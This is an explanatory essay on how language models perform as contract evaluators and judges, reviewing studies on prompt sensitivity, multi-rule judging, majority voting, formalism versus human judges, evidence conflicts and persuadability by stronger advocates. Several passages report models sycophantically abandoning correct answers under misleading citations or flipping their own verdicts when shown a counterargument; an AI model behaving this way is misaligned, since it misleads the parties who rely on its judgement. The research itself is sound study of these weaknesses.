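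The study also compared the models with about 1,300 people, who gave roughly 30 judgements on each claim. GPT-4, when asked the plain yes/no question, came closest to the human answers. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation between claims in the share of people who said "covered" (R² = 0.60). They could also predict the majority's view on 83% of claims, but only with a cut-off that the researchers had chosen using the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority on 61% of claims.

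In one claim, the policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". A sculptor had filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, while only 17% of people did.

Apart from GPT-4, Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond reading large amounts of text and learning to follow instructions. Newsom's argument relies on models having read so much text, and the results are good evidence that this isn't enough. The results are weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which have had much more training of other kinds. Purushothama and colleagues also question whether a model that defines "landscaping" is describing how people use the word. It may be summarising what dictionaries and online discussions say about the word, which can differ from usage.

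### Objections that better models would not remove

Some critics would still object if models gave more consistent answers. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that inferring ordinary meaning always requires discretion, and that applying a legal term is unavoidably a value judgement. They also argue that crowdsourcing the meaning of law lacks democratic legitimacy, so even a model that imitated ordinary people perfectly would have no authority to settle what the law means.

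The objection about democracy seems much weaker for a private contract than for a statute. Two companies can agree to let a named model define "down", just as they can agree to use a particular dictionary. The objection about discretion still applies, because someone has to choose the model and the question. Purushothama and colleagues' results show how much the question can affect the answer.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe a related problem in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the process by which people would normally argue it out. They accept that models often have to choose, as arbitrators do, but they worry that a model's choice can look final, spread through thousands of uses, and come without the reasons and opportunities for challenge that institutions usually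 provide. In the uptime dispute, a model might report 346 minutes of downtime without mentioning that it had counted pages that took forty seconds to load. The supplier would then have only a number to contest. Requiring the model to list the possible readings before choosing one would at least show the parties where it had made a choice.

Kieffaber, in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country where a model called Judge.AI decides every case and will tell anyone in advance how it would rule. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to apply the words of the law as written, should welcome this because it would make the law perfectly predictable. Companies could do something similar on a smaller scale by asking their chosen evaluator, before signing, how it would rule on slow pages. However, the hypothetical assumes that the advance answer will match the later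 ruling, which would require the same model and probably the same wording. A supplier's real dispute would also involve many emails that nobody had when they asked.

### One clause at a time or the whole contract

A supplier may owe dozens of duties under one contract. Someone checking compliance can give a model the whole contract and ask what the supplier has breached, or ask about each duty separately. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that the two methods often give different results.

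The 57 rules, ranging from "Be warm" to "Do not lie", came from a simplified version of the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged whether the AI's side of 500 conversations broke any rule. Each model checked the rules all together and one at a time, with five runs of each method. Breaking one rule counted as breaking the set, so the two methods should have agreed. Depending on the model, the methods disagreed on roughly 10–30% of conversations when there were two rules and 40–80% when there were 57.

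The models were nearly always more lenient when they saw the whole list of rules. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI recommended trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when it saw all 57.

The models' verdicts on individual rules changed, but the models combined those verdicts correctly. When they had to record a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the recorded ones.

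The study can't show which method was right, because it had no reference verdicts. Some of the growth in disagreement could also come from false alarms in the separate checks. If each check wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, two checks produce at least one false alarm in 4% of conversations, and 57 checks do so in 68%. False alarms don't explain why the models became more lenient on individual rules. Many of the largest changes involved rules such as "Be concise and conversational". A judge that sees only that rule may fault a long answer that another rule encourages.

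Contracts contain many clauses that modify one another. Suppose the uptime contract also excludes planned maintenance from downtime, and 150 of the 346 minutes in the buyer's log were planned maintenance. The remaining 196 minutes are within the limit of 216, so the supplier kept its promise even according to the buyer's log. An evaluator given only the uptime clause would find a breach. Giving it the whole contract would let it apply the exclusion, but if it behaves like the models in the study, it may also excuse a real breach of some other duty.

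A sensible approach would therefore be to ask the model about each duty separately and include the definitions and exceptions that apply to it. Liao and colleagues similarly supplied each rule with any other rules it mentioned. An institution could also have the model assess the whole contract at once, then send a person the duties for which the two methods give different results.

Telling the evaluator to work through every rule reduced disagreement for three of the six models but increased it for two. Training helped more, cutting one model's disagreement rate from 71% to 37.5% on new conversations. The researchers also had a model rewrite the rules, and the two best versions stated which rules prevailed and added exemptions. These versions removed the disagreement in 18% and 21% of conversations and introduced it in 4%. Contract drafters already have a similar tool, a clause that sets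 which document prevails in a conflict.

### Contradictions inside a contract

Sometimes the contract itself is inconsistent. If the main text requires 99.5% uptime and a schedule at the back requires 99.0%, an evaluator's verdict may depend on which passage it relies on. The evaluator should report the conflict.

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, built a test of this by using a language model to plant flaws in contracts from existing collections, which produced more than 7,500 altered contracts. The flaws included vague language, missing terms, misused definitions, broken structure and direct inconsistencies. Some made one part of a contract conflict with another, and others made the contract conflict with the law. Three language-technology researchers checked a quarter of the planted flaws and accepted 98.6% of them, though none took part as a lawyer.

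The simplest task was to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. On one of the two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash was only about 48% accurate because it flagged nearly every contract. The published figures imply that it flagged around 92% of the altered contracts and 95% of the unaltered ones, so a flag gave almost no indication of whether a contract had been altered. The other three models missed more of the altered contracts and also raised many false alarms.

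The benchmark may be too harsh in counting every alarm about an unaltered contract as false, since real contracts often contain mistakes. The four models were also small or dated by the standards of late 2025. Still, asking a model whether a long contract has anything wrong with it seems a poor way to find a particular conflict. Asking for the two conflicting passages would be more useful, because a person can then compare them.

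Two AI models used as graders gave the explanations around 4 out of 5 for clarity but mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 for completeness. When a planted flaw broke a law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. An arbitrator could easily miss what such a clear explanation leaves out.

### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for an unstable evaluator is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a single run on the uptime file finds for the buyer with probability 0.8, and the runs are independent in the statistical sense. Two runs disagree if the first finds for the buyer and the second for the supplier, or the other way round:

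0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

So the parties would get conflicting verdicts 32% of the time. With five runs, the buyer wins the vote if at least three go its way. Adding the chances of exactly three, four and five gives:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

The majority of five runs finds for the buyer about 94% of the time. Two separate votes of five runs would disagree only 11% of the time, and adding more runs to each vote would reduce the disagreement further.

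| Runs in each vote | Majority finds for the buyer | Two votes disagree | Verdict is correct if the supplier should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 94% | 11% | 6% |
| 11 | 99% | 2% | 1% |

As the last column shows, voting makes the evaluator's most common answer more likely to be the final result, whether or not that answer is right. If the contract excludes slow pages from downtime but the evaluator counts them on most runs, the supplier has a worse chance with a vote of eleven runs than with a single run. A unanimous vote would then look like strong evidence, even though all eleven runs had misread the contract in the same way.

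Voting also helps little when the question is close. If each run has a 0.55 probability of finding for the buyer, a majority of five will do so only 59% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 270 runs. Giving the arbitrator the split would be more honest than running the model until the result looks settled.

At temperature 0, repeated runs may not count as separate votes. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, identical runs of Qwen almost never disagreed, so five of them would give hardly more information than one. Varying the order of the briefs and the wording of the question is more useful, because it can expose a mistake that identical runs repeat. For example, if each party's brief goes first in two of four runs, an evaluator that always favours the first brief will favour each party twice.

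Somebody then has to decide how to treat a tie. In the same study, changing only the tie rule, from no verdict to a coin toss, shifted the estimated effect of a lower temperature on accuracy by almost ten percentage points. In arbitration, a tie could count against the party that has to prove its case, or a person could decide the question.

The parties should agree on that rule, the model, the prompts and the number of runs before anyone sees a verdict. Otherwise the supplier could run the file through the model privately and show the arbitrator only the result it likes. With a 20% chance of winning each run, it has a 67% chance of at least one favourable verdict in five runs, and rewording the question might improve those odds.

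## How model verdicts compare with those of human judges

An AI model that gives the same verdict on every run may still decide differently from the person it replaces. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago compared language models with human judges. They twice gave models a case that other researchers had already given to US federal judges, and kept the conditions nearly the same.

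### A war crimes appeal

The first case was an appeal to the international tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn had asked federal judges whether to uphold the lower court's decision. The judges had 55 minutes and read briefs on one easily understood point of law. Spamann and Klöhn report 32 judges, while Posner and Saran count 31.

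The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which had no bearing on the legal point, and whether an earlier ruling (a precedent) supported the lower court's decision or went against it. The judges' rate of upholding the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had expected it to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

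Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found that the precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's verdicts and sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among judges. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. None of these attempts worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes how GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

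With only about 16 human judges per defendant, the 45-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 30 points, so sympathy may have mattered a little or a great deal. Spamann and Klöhn also describe their precedent as weak. A good lawyer might give it little weight, and GPT-4o's strong response could mean that it follows whatever precedent is in the file. Earlier awards usually don't bind arbitrators, so a supplier could gain more than it should from citing one favourable award.

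### A car accident and two states' laws

The second case was more ordinary. When a car accident involves more than one US state, a court first has to choose which state's law applies. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an invented case of this kind. Some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies, though Klerman and Spamann took this to require the law of the state where both drivers lived.

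The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both drivers lived in the other state. Either the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party. The case had eight versions, and each judge had 50 minutes to decide one. The choice of state law mattered because it could determine whether the plaintiff's damages were capped.

Posner and Saran gave the problem to GPT-5 and several other models in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade press, gives these scores:

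| Decision-maker | Verdicts that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Each state's law is the right answer in half of the eight versions, so a model that always chose Kansas would score 50% without applying any law, as would a judge who always chose the law with the higher damages.

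The judges followed the law 52% of the time, which is close to chance, but they probably leaned towards particular answers rather than guessing. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the paper, reports that every judge followed the law in two of the four Wyoming versions. If the groups were about equal in size, the judges followed it only about 36% of the time in the other six versions, which is worse than chance. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on a conflict-of-laws blog, Klerman and Spamann report some bias towards plaintiffs, and that judges under South Dakota's standard tended to apply the law of the accident site anyway. In a 2021 draft, they also mention that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

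This time, sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. The evidence that sympathy sways judges but not AI models therefore comes only from the war crimes appeal.

GPT-5's perfect score should also be discounted somewhat. All of its runs were on eight versions of one legal problem. Klerman and Spamann had circulated their draft four years before OpenAI released GPT-5, so its training data may have included the answers they counted as correct. And for South Dakota, a "correct" answer is one that agrees with two scholars about what an open-ended standard requires. Still, GPT-5 scored far better than GPT-4.1, which suggests that newer models have become much better at applying a stated legal test to stated facts.

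### Whether the judges made mistakes

Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning that it decides cases by applying the legal rules and disregards everything else. The opposing school, legal realism, holds that judges also respond to fairness, policy and sympathy, whatever their opinions say. Posner explained the models' behaviour in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said that models learn law from judicial opinions, which contain the "official story" that judges simply follow the law, and that they have much less information about what influenced the judges' decisions.

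If a judge's job is to apply the law, the human departures from it in both experiments were errors and GPT-5 is the better judge. Posner and Saran lean toward the human judges. They argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They also see a clue in the fact that GPT-4o decided like a law student. Most people think professional judges are better than students, so, they reason, GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge who quotes both passages, writes that the one about students "cracked us up".

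The comparison with students is weak evidence that judges depart from the law out of wisdom. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a hearing or spotting a lying witness, but no better at ignoring a defendant's charm. Neither experiment measured whether the judges' departures led to better outcomes. In the war crimes appeal, it's hard to see why it would be wise to let a defendant's character settle an unrelated point of law.

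The judges' decisions are easier to defend in South Dakota, where the "most significant relationship" test is a standard that gives them discretion. As Computertrends notes, Posner and Saran accept that an apparent inconsistency may be a deliberate attempt to avoid an unjust result. The place of the accident is one of the connections a judge may weigh under the test. A judge who relied on it may have been exercising judgement or may have applied the older rule out of habit, and the verdicts alone don't show which.

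Reading the judges' reasons might not help either. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that society accepts judges' opinions as legitimate because they reason forward in a principled way from the legal sources to a conclusion, and that a model's fluent text only appears to do this. Posner objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. But Spamann and Klöhn found the same problem in human judges, whose decisions changed with the defendant's character although none of their written reasons mentioned it. If anything, this counts against relying on written reasons from either judges or models.

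*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) offers the broadest evidence on formalism, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total. Each experiment used short cases in which following a rule conflicted with doing justice. The human participants balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice.

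This suggests that "formalist" describes how models respond to a particular instruction. Rewriting one line of its prompt could turn an evaluator into the opposite of a formalist. The models lacked a middle position. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts, perhaps because sympathy had no legal relevance in their case.

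The two studies also differ on precedent, which strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal but had little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's cases. Those models may have changed little because they were already following the rule.

Models do respond to some facts that should not matter. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, the models returned guilty verdicts 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people, but showed the same bias against White defendants. Jurors have to decide what happened, whereas both of Posner and Saran's experiments asked a question of law. A model that follows a legal test closely could still be swayed by irrelevant facts when it has to decide whose account of the outage to believe.

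### What formalism would do to the uptime contract

Suppose a contract lets the buyer terminate after any month with uptime below 99.5%, and the supplier's system was down for 217 minutes, one more than the contract allows. A formalist evaluator finds a breach, and the buyer can end a three-year deal over one extra minute. A human arbitrator might try to avoid that result, for example by doubting that either log is accurate to the minute.

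For two companies with lawyers, the formalist answer seems right. They chose a number to avoid arguing about what was fair, and they could have included a margin or a milder penalty. The supplier presumably set its price with that risk in mind. An arbitrator who excuses the extra minute gives the supplier a better contract than the one it signed. The case for leniency is stronger if the supplier is a two-person firm that had to accept the buyer's standard terms, but some legal systems have doctrines for that situation, which a formalist evaluator could also apply.

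The promise of "reasonable efforts" is different because its wording doesn't settle what counts as compliance. If the supplier's only database engineer spent the week of the outage in hospital, that fact is sympathetic but legally irrelevant to the uptime promise, unless the contract excuses such events. It is relevant to the promise of reasonable efforts, because it is evidence of what the supplier could have done. GPT-4o was right to dismiss the sympathetic facts in the war crimes appeal, but the experimenters had chosen facts that were legally irrelevant, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have taken relevant ones into account.

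GPT-5's score in South Dakota is also weak evidence of how well it would apply this clause. Klerman and Spamann believed that the standard had one correct answer, which a careful reader could find in the legal materials. No such materials specify how quickly this supplier should have fixed this defect, so an evaluator might adopt its own fixed limit, as some models did in the study by Patel and colleagues, and apply it perfectly.

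Katz and Zamir's results suggest taking care with the wording of the prompt. An evaluator told to "reach a fair result" on the whole file may stop enforcing the 99.5% requirement, while one told to apply the contract strictly may ignore the engineer in hospital. Asking about each duty separately would also let the institution tailor each instruction to the duty and send the answer on reasonable efforts to a person.

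Less variation between verdicts is an advantage for the parties, but it can make a model look better in a study than it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, so a model that always picks a middling number will score well whether or not it has analyzed the case correctly. In a dispute over $40,000, an evaluator that always awarded half would look good compared with arbitrators who disagreed widely, even if the contract entitled one party to the full amount.

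### Written judgments before a Polish examining committee

A Polish study tested something closer to an arbitrator's whole job than choosing between two states' laws, and the results were much worse. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public procurement, the process by which public bodies award contracts. Candidates for the Chamber take a test of 50 questions with three options each. They then have two hours to analyse a case and write a judgment, which an examining committee marks out of 100.

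Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, on the 2025 examination. The models could search a collection of Polish legal texts. They did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. The committee gave GPT-4.1's judgment 37 points, Claude's 30 and Bielik's 8. Karp and colleagues list invented content, wrong citations of legal provisions and weak arguments among the problems.

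A model grader gave far higher scores than the committee, with 90 points for Claude's judgment and 85 for Bielik's. That five-point gap compares with 22 points in the committee's scores. An institution that relied on the grader would have thought both models ready for work and would hardly have noticed that one was much worse than the other. The researchers had also been encouraged by preliminary tests on five past examinations, where the models' results looked fairly good.

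The age of the models probably explains part of the apparent contradiction between Posner and Saran's findings and the Polish examination results. GPT-4.1, which was tested in both studies, wrote the best of the three Polish judgments but still failed, and it scored 50% on the car accident problem, no better than chance. GPT-5 did not take the Polish examination, and a 2026 model might score considerably higher than 37.

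The difference in tasks also explains part of the difference in results. In the car accident case, the materials presented the issue and left two possible answers. A candidate in Poland has to find the issues, check formal requirements such as whether the appeal arrived in time, cite the right provisions and explain the result. Karp and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Brazil's bar examination, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but did badly at drafting a legal petition. The Polish marks also cover the quality of the whole judgment. A judgment can earn 37 points and still find for the right party, so these marks can't be compared directly with a percentage of correct verdicts.

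The sample of three judgments on one case shows that a model grader can be wrong by 60 or 77 points, but it is too small to estimate how often that happens. A different grader or a stricter marking scheme might have done better.

Lawyers don't always give models low marks. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes a study in which sixteen professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Contract law is closer to the uptime dispute than Polish procurement is, but the study tested models as tutors, and explaining breach of contract to a student takes different skills from deciding whether a particular supplier committed one. A win also shows only that a professor preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's, not that the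 answer would meet a fixed standard like the Polish committee's pass mark.

### When people barely agree

Human performance is a poor benchmark for some parts of a dispute. In mediation, a neutral person helps the parties reach their own settlement but cannot impose one. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models play the parties and the mediator in 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. Legal experts then compared simulated and human mediations of 20 disputes. On most of the 18 aspects they considered, they usually called a tie. They preferred the simulated mediator's first proposal in ten disputes and the human's in two. On awareness of fairness, they favored the human mediator in five disputes and the simulated one in two, with thirteen ties.

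The simulation also needed a judge to rate each mediation. On the parties' satisfaction, human raters reached a kappa of only 0.344, while the models' kappas ranged from 0.229 to 0.358. The best model was therefore about as good as a person at a task that people do inconsistently. Because matching human performance can be a low standard, an institution that advertises it should also publish how well its human experts agreed.

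The parties' satisfaction matters less in arbitration than in mediation, because an arbitrator can issue an award that one party hates. But arbitrators may disagree just as often about "reasonable efforts", and if a model only matched them, the losing party would have little reason to think its verdict was right.

### Predicting and matching real decisions

Most of these studies used invented or simplified cases. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) instead asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict the outcome of every case argued before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual performance measures overstated their ability. For example, the Court overturns more decisions than it upholds, so always predicting a reversal would score well. Predicting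 a court's decision also differs from deciding a case well, because a good prediction has to account for the court's biases.

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) make the boldest claim about arbitration. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, they say that Arbitrus, a product they are selling, "performs just as well as human arbitrators right now". None of the experiments described here compared a model's verdicts with real arbitral awards, which is hard for outsiders to do because most awards are private. An arbitration institution could make the comparison using its own closed cases, ideally with several new arbitrators also deciding each one.

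## How models weigh evidence and the parties' arguments

In Posner and Saran's experiments, the models received settled facts and only had to apply the law. The parties to an arbitration often disagree about the facts, so an evaluator must also decide what happened. In the uptime dispute, it has to judge whether each log is genuine and unaltered, reconcile the logs where they conflict, and decide who loses if it is still unsure.

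The law handles the remaining doubt through the burden and standard of proof. The burden determines which party loses if a fact stays unproven, and it usually falls on the party asserting the fact. The standard determines how strong the evidence must be. In most civil disputes it is the balance of probabilities, which *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) expresses as a probability above 0.5. The threshold is a policy choice, since a higher one protects defendants but makes it harder for claimants to win.

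### Standard of proof and calibration

Suppose the evaluator puts a probability of 0.6 on the buyer's log being right and 0.4 on the supplier's. The buyer, which has to prove the breach, wins on the balance of probabilities but would lose under a stricter standard that required 0.75.

Taking an average of the two totals weighted by these probabilities can mislead, just as splitting the difference can. If the evaluator thought the buyer's log had only a 0.2 probability of being correct, the average would be 0.2 × 346 + 0.8 × 190 = 221 minutes, which is over the limit of 216. The evaluator would find a breach even though it believed the supplier was 80% likely to have kept its promise.

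A similar problem arises when the buyer has to prove two facts. Say the contract also requires the buyer to report downtime within ten days, and the evaluator gives a probability of 0.7 that the report arrived in time. If the two facts are independent, the probability that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* argues that each fact only has to meet the standard individually, in which case the buyer wins. An evaluator that is asked a single question about the buyer's whole case might find for the supplier.

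All of this assumes that the evaluator is well calibrated, meaning that the findings it rates at 0.6 are correct about 60% of the time. If a well-calibrated evaluator gives the buyer's version a probability of 0.6 in each of 100 disputes, finding for the buyer every time produces about 40 wrong verdicts. If the buyer is right in only 45 of those disputes, that policy produces 55 wrong verdicts, while rejecting every claim would produce 45. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* warns that models' confidence scores often fail to match their accuracy and tend to be too high. An institution could check calibration by grouping its closed cases by the evaluator's stated probability and counting how often the experts agreed with the finding in each group.

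### Reconciling the two logs

One probability for a whole log is crude, because both logs could be honest and partly wrong. Suppose the buyer's monitoring tool runs in its own office, so a broken office connection looks like downtime. The supplier's log runs on the same servers as the ordering system and stops recording when they lose power. Lining the logs up by time might divide the 156 disputed minutes as follows:

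- 90 minutes when pages loaded very slowly
- 40 minutes when the buyer's office connection had failed
- 26 minutes when the supplier's log has a gap

Adding the 26 minutes to the supplier's 190 gives 216, the maximum the contract allows, so the supplier has kept its promise unless slow pages count as downtime.

Ordinary software should do this sorting and adding. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a platform that prepares evidence of racial bias in Californian sentencing. Conventional code calculates the statistics, and a language model only explains them, because models often get such calculations wrong. Human reviewers gave 30 of the platform's reports an average of 0.80 out of 1 for explaining the margins of error, but only 0.61 for discussing sample size. An explanation can therefore be incomplete even when the numbers are correct, for example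 if it gives the supplier's total without mentioning the gap in the supplier's log.

### Conflicting, missing and false evidence

A good evaluator should notice when the evidence conflicts. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested this with factual claims and evidence that annotators had already collected for each. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims labelled as conflicting, they often picked a side anyway:

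| Model | Picked a side on conflicting evidence |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% |

The fuller instructions explained the "conflicting" label at length, gave three examples of it and told the models not to reduce such cases to one side. When the instructions only named the four labels, all four models picked a side on about 60% of the conflicting claims. Under the fuller instructions, the models also picked a side on 9% to 29% of the 35 claims with insufficient evidence.

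Models that had picked a side could often still identify the conflict in the evidence. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes, with quotations from both sides, for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The other two models failed a check of whether this follow-up question worked for them.

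Confidence scores did not reveal the errors either. An older panel of three models was well calibrated on claims whose evidence pointed one way. On claims with conflicting evidence, its average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side, compared with 0.93 for its correct verdicts on one-sided claims. Good calibration on easy disputes may therefore be a poor guide to calibration on a file with two contradictory logs.

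Xu's results don't transfer directly to arbitration. The study counts picking a side as an error because its dataset labels the evidence as conflicting, and no independent reviewers confirmed those labels. An arbitrator eventually has to pick a side, and may have good reasons to trust one log more. But the evaluator should report the conflict first, then weigh the evidence, and apply the burden of proof if it still can't decide. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* argues that a system that decides a fact on insufficient evidence, instead of treating it as unproven, would undermine procedural justice.

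False evidence is harder to study, and the closest experiment concerns false legal authorities rather than forged documents. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested models on questions of European Union law, adding either reliable or misleading citations. Models could correct a wrong answer when given reliable citations, but could also abandon a right answer when the citations were misleading. Larger models were more prone to rationalise the false authority, so using a larger model may not help.

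A forged log could be more dangerous than a false citation, because outsiders can't check the supplier's servers the way they can look up a statute. If someone deleted 100 minutes of downtime from a text file before submitting it, the file might show no sign of the change. Forethought regards digital evidence about real-world events as an unsolved problem. An evaluator can compare the log with other records, such as the hosting company's, but it shouldn't treat a plausible format as proof that the log is authentic.

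### How much the better advocate matters

An evaluator should be open to persuasion, since there is little point in hearing the parties otherwise, but it should not decide for whichever party writes better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how far the quality of the writing sways AI evaluators.

Like Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, they used o1's summaries of appeal decisions that had split the judges. The 15 cases included five each from US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then acted as advocates. Each wrote several arguments for each side of every case, with a limit of 300 words and an instruction to stay faithful to the facts. This produced 1,200 arguments.

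Suttle and Lillis tested 20 AI judge set-ups in about 24,000 trials. Some set-ups used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. In each trial, the judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, each written by a different advocate. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win half the time against any other if the quality of advocacy made no difference.

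The stronger advocate won more often before every judge. Its win rate across all pairs of advocates ranged from 58% to 70%, depending on the judge. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it ranged from 63% to 91%. The table gives results for six of the judges when the arguments were written without access to those made in the real case.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, all pairs | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Reversing the order changes the winner | One-sided argument changes the verdict |
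|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The first three rows and the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite row show results at the higher reasoning setting, and the GPT-5 nano row shows results at the minimal one. Suttle and Lillis replaced Gemini 3 Pro with version 3.1 for the last two columns because Google had withdrawn the older model.

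These win rates understate how much a party's chances depend on its advocate. If the stronger advocate wins 72% of the time, the weaker one wins 28%, so swapping advocates changes a party's average chance of winning by 44 percentage points. With DeepSeek-chat as the judge, the most unequal pair produced a difference of about 80 points. The supplier might be a two-person firm using a free chatbot, while the buyer pays for the best model available and a lawyer to edit its output.

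Better human lawyers presumably also win more often, and the study did not include human judges for comparison. The size of the effect also depends on the case, and it should be much smaller for a question with a clear answer, such as whether 190 minutes is less than 216, than for whether a party made "reasonable efforts".

A low score in the first column doesn't always mean that a model is hard to persuade. GPT-5 nano scored low, but it changed its original verdict 82% of the time when it read an argument for only one side. It seems to have been bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so a better advocate had little advantage. The larger models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rarely changed their verdicts in this test, which suggests that they relied more on their own analysis.

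The Claude models had a different weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% to 66% of cases when it was shown that verdict followed by an argument against it, compared with 11% to 18% when it was shown only the argument. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to change its verdict when it was also shown the earlier one. Letting one party comment on a draft verdict in the same conversation could therefore give that party a large advantage, at least with some models.

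### What made arguments persuasive

Some of the effect came from legal content, which would be a good reason to be persuaded. Suttle and Lillis had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself, and only one copy had seen the arguments made in the real case. The better-informed copy won 51% to 68% of the time in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, though only one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself. The quality of advocacy also tended to matter more in US cases than in Irish ones, though this difference was significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons. Models probably know more US law, so they may have been responding to legal substance in the US cases.

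Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. But an advocate may turn to purpose when the wording is against its client, so relying on wording may not be the better strategy. Making more points helped with some judges, including all four set-ups of Alibaba's Qwen3, but hurt with Gemini 3 Pro.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both gave GPT-5.1 the highest win rate, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs (kappa 0.116), so their choices are a weak standard for whether the AI judges were persuaded by the right things.

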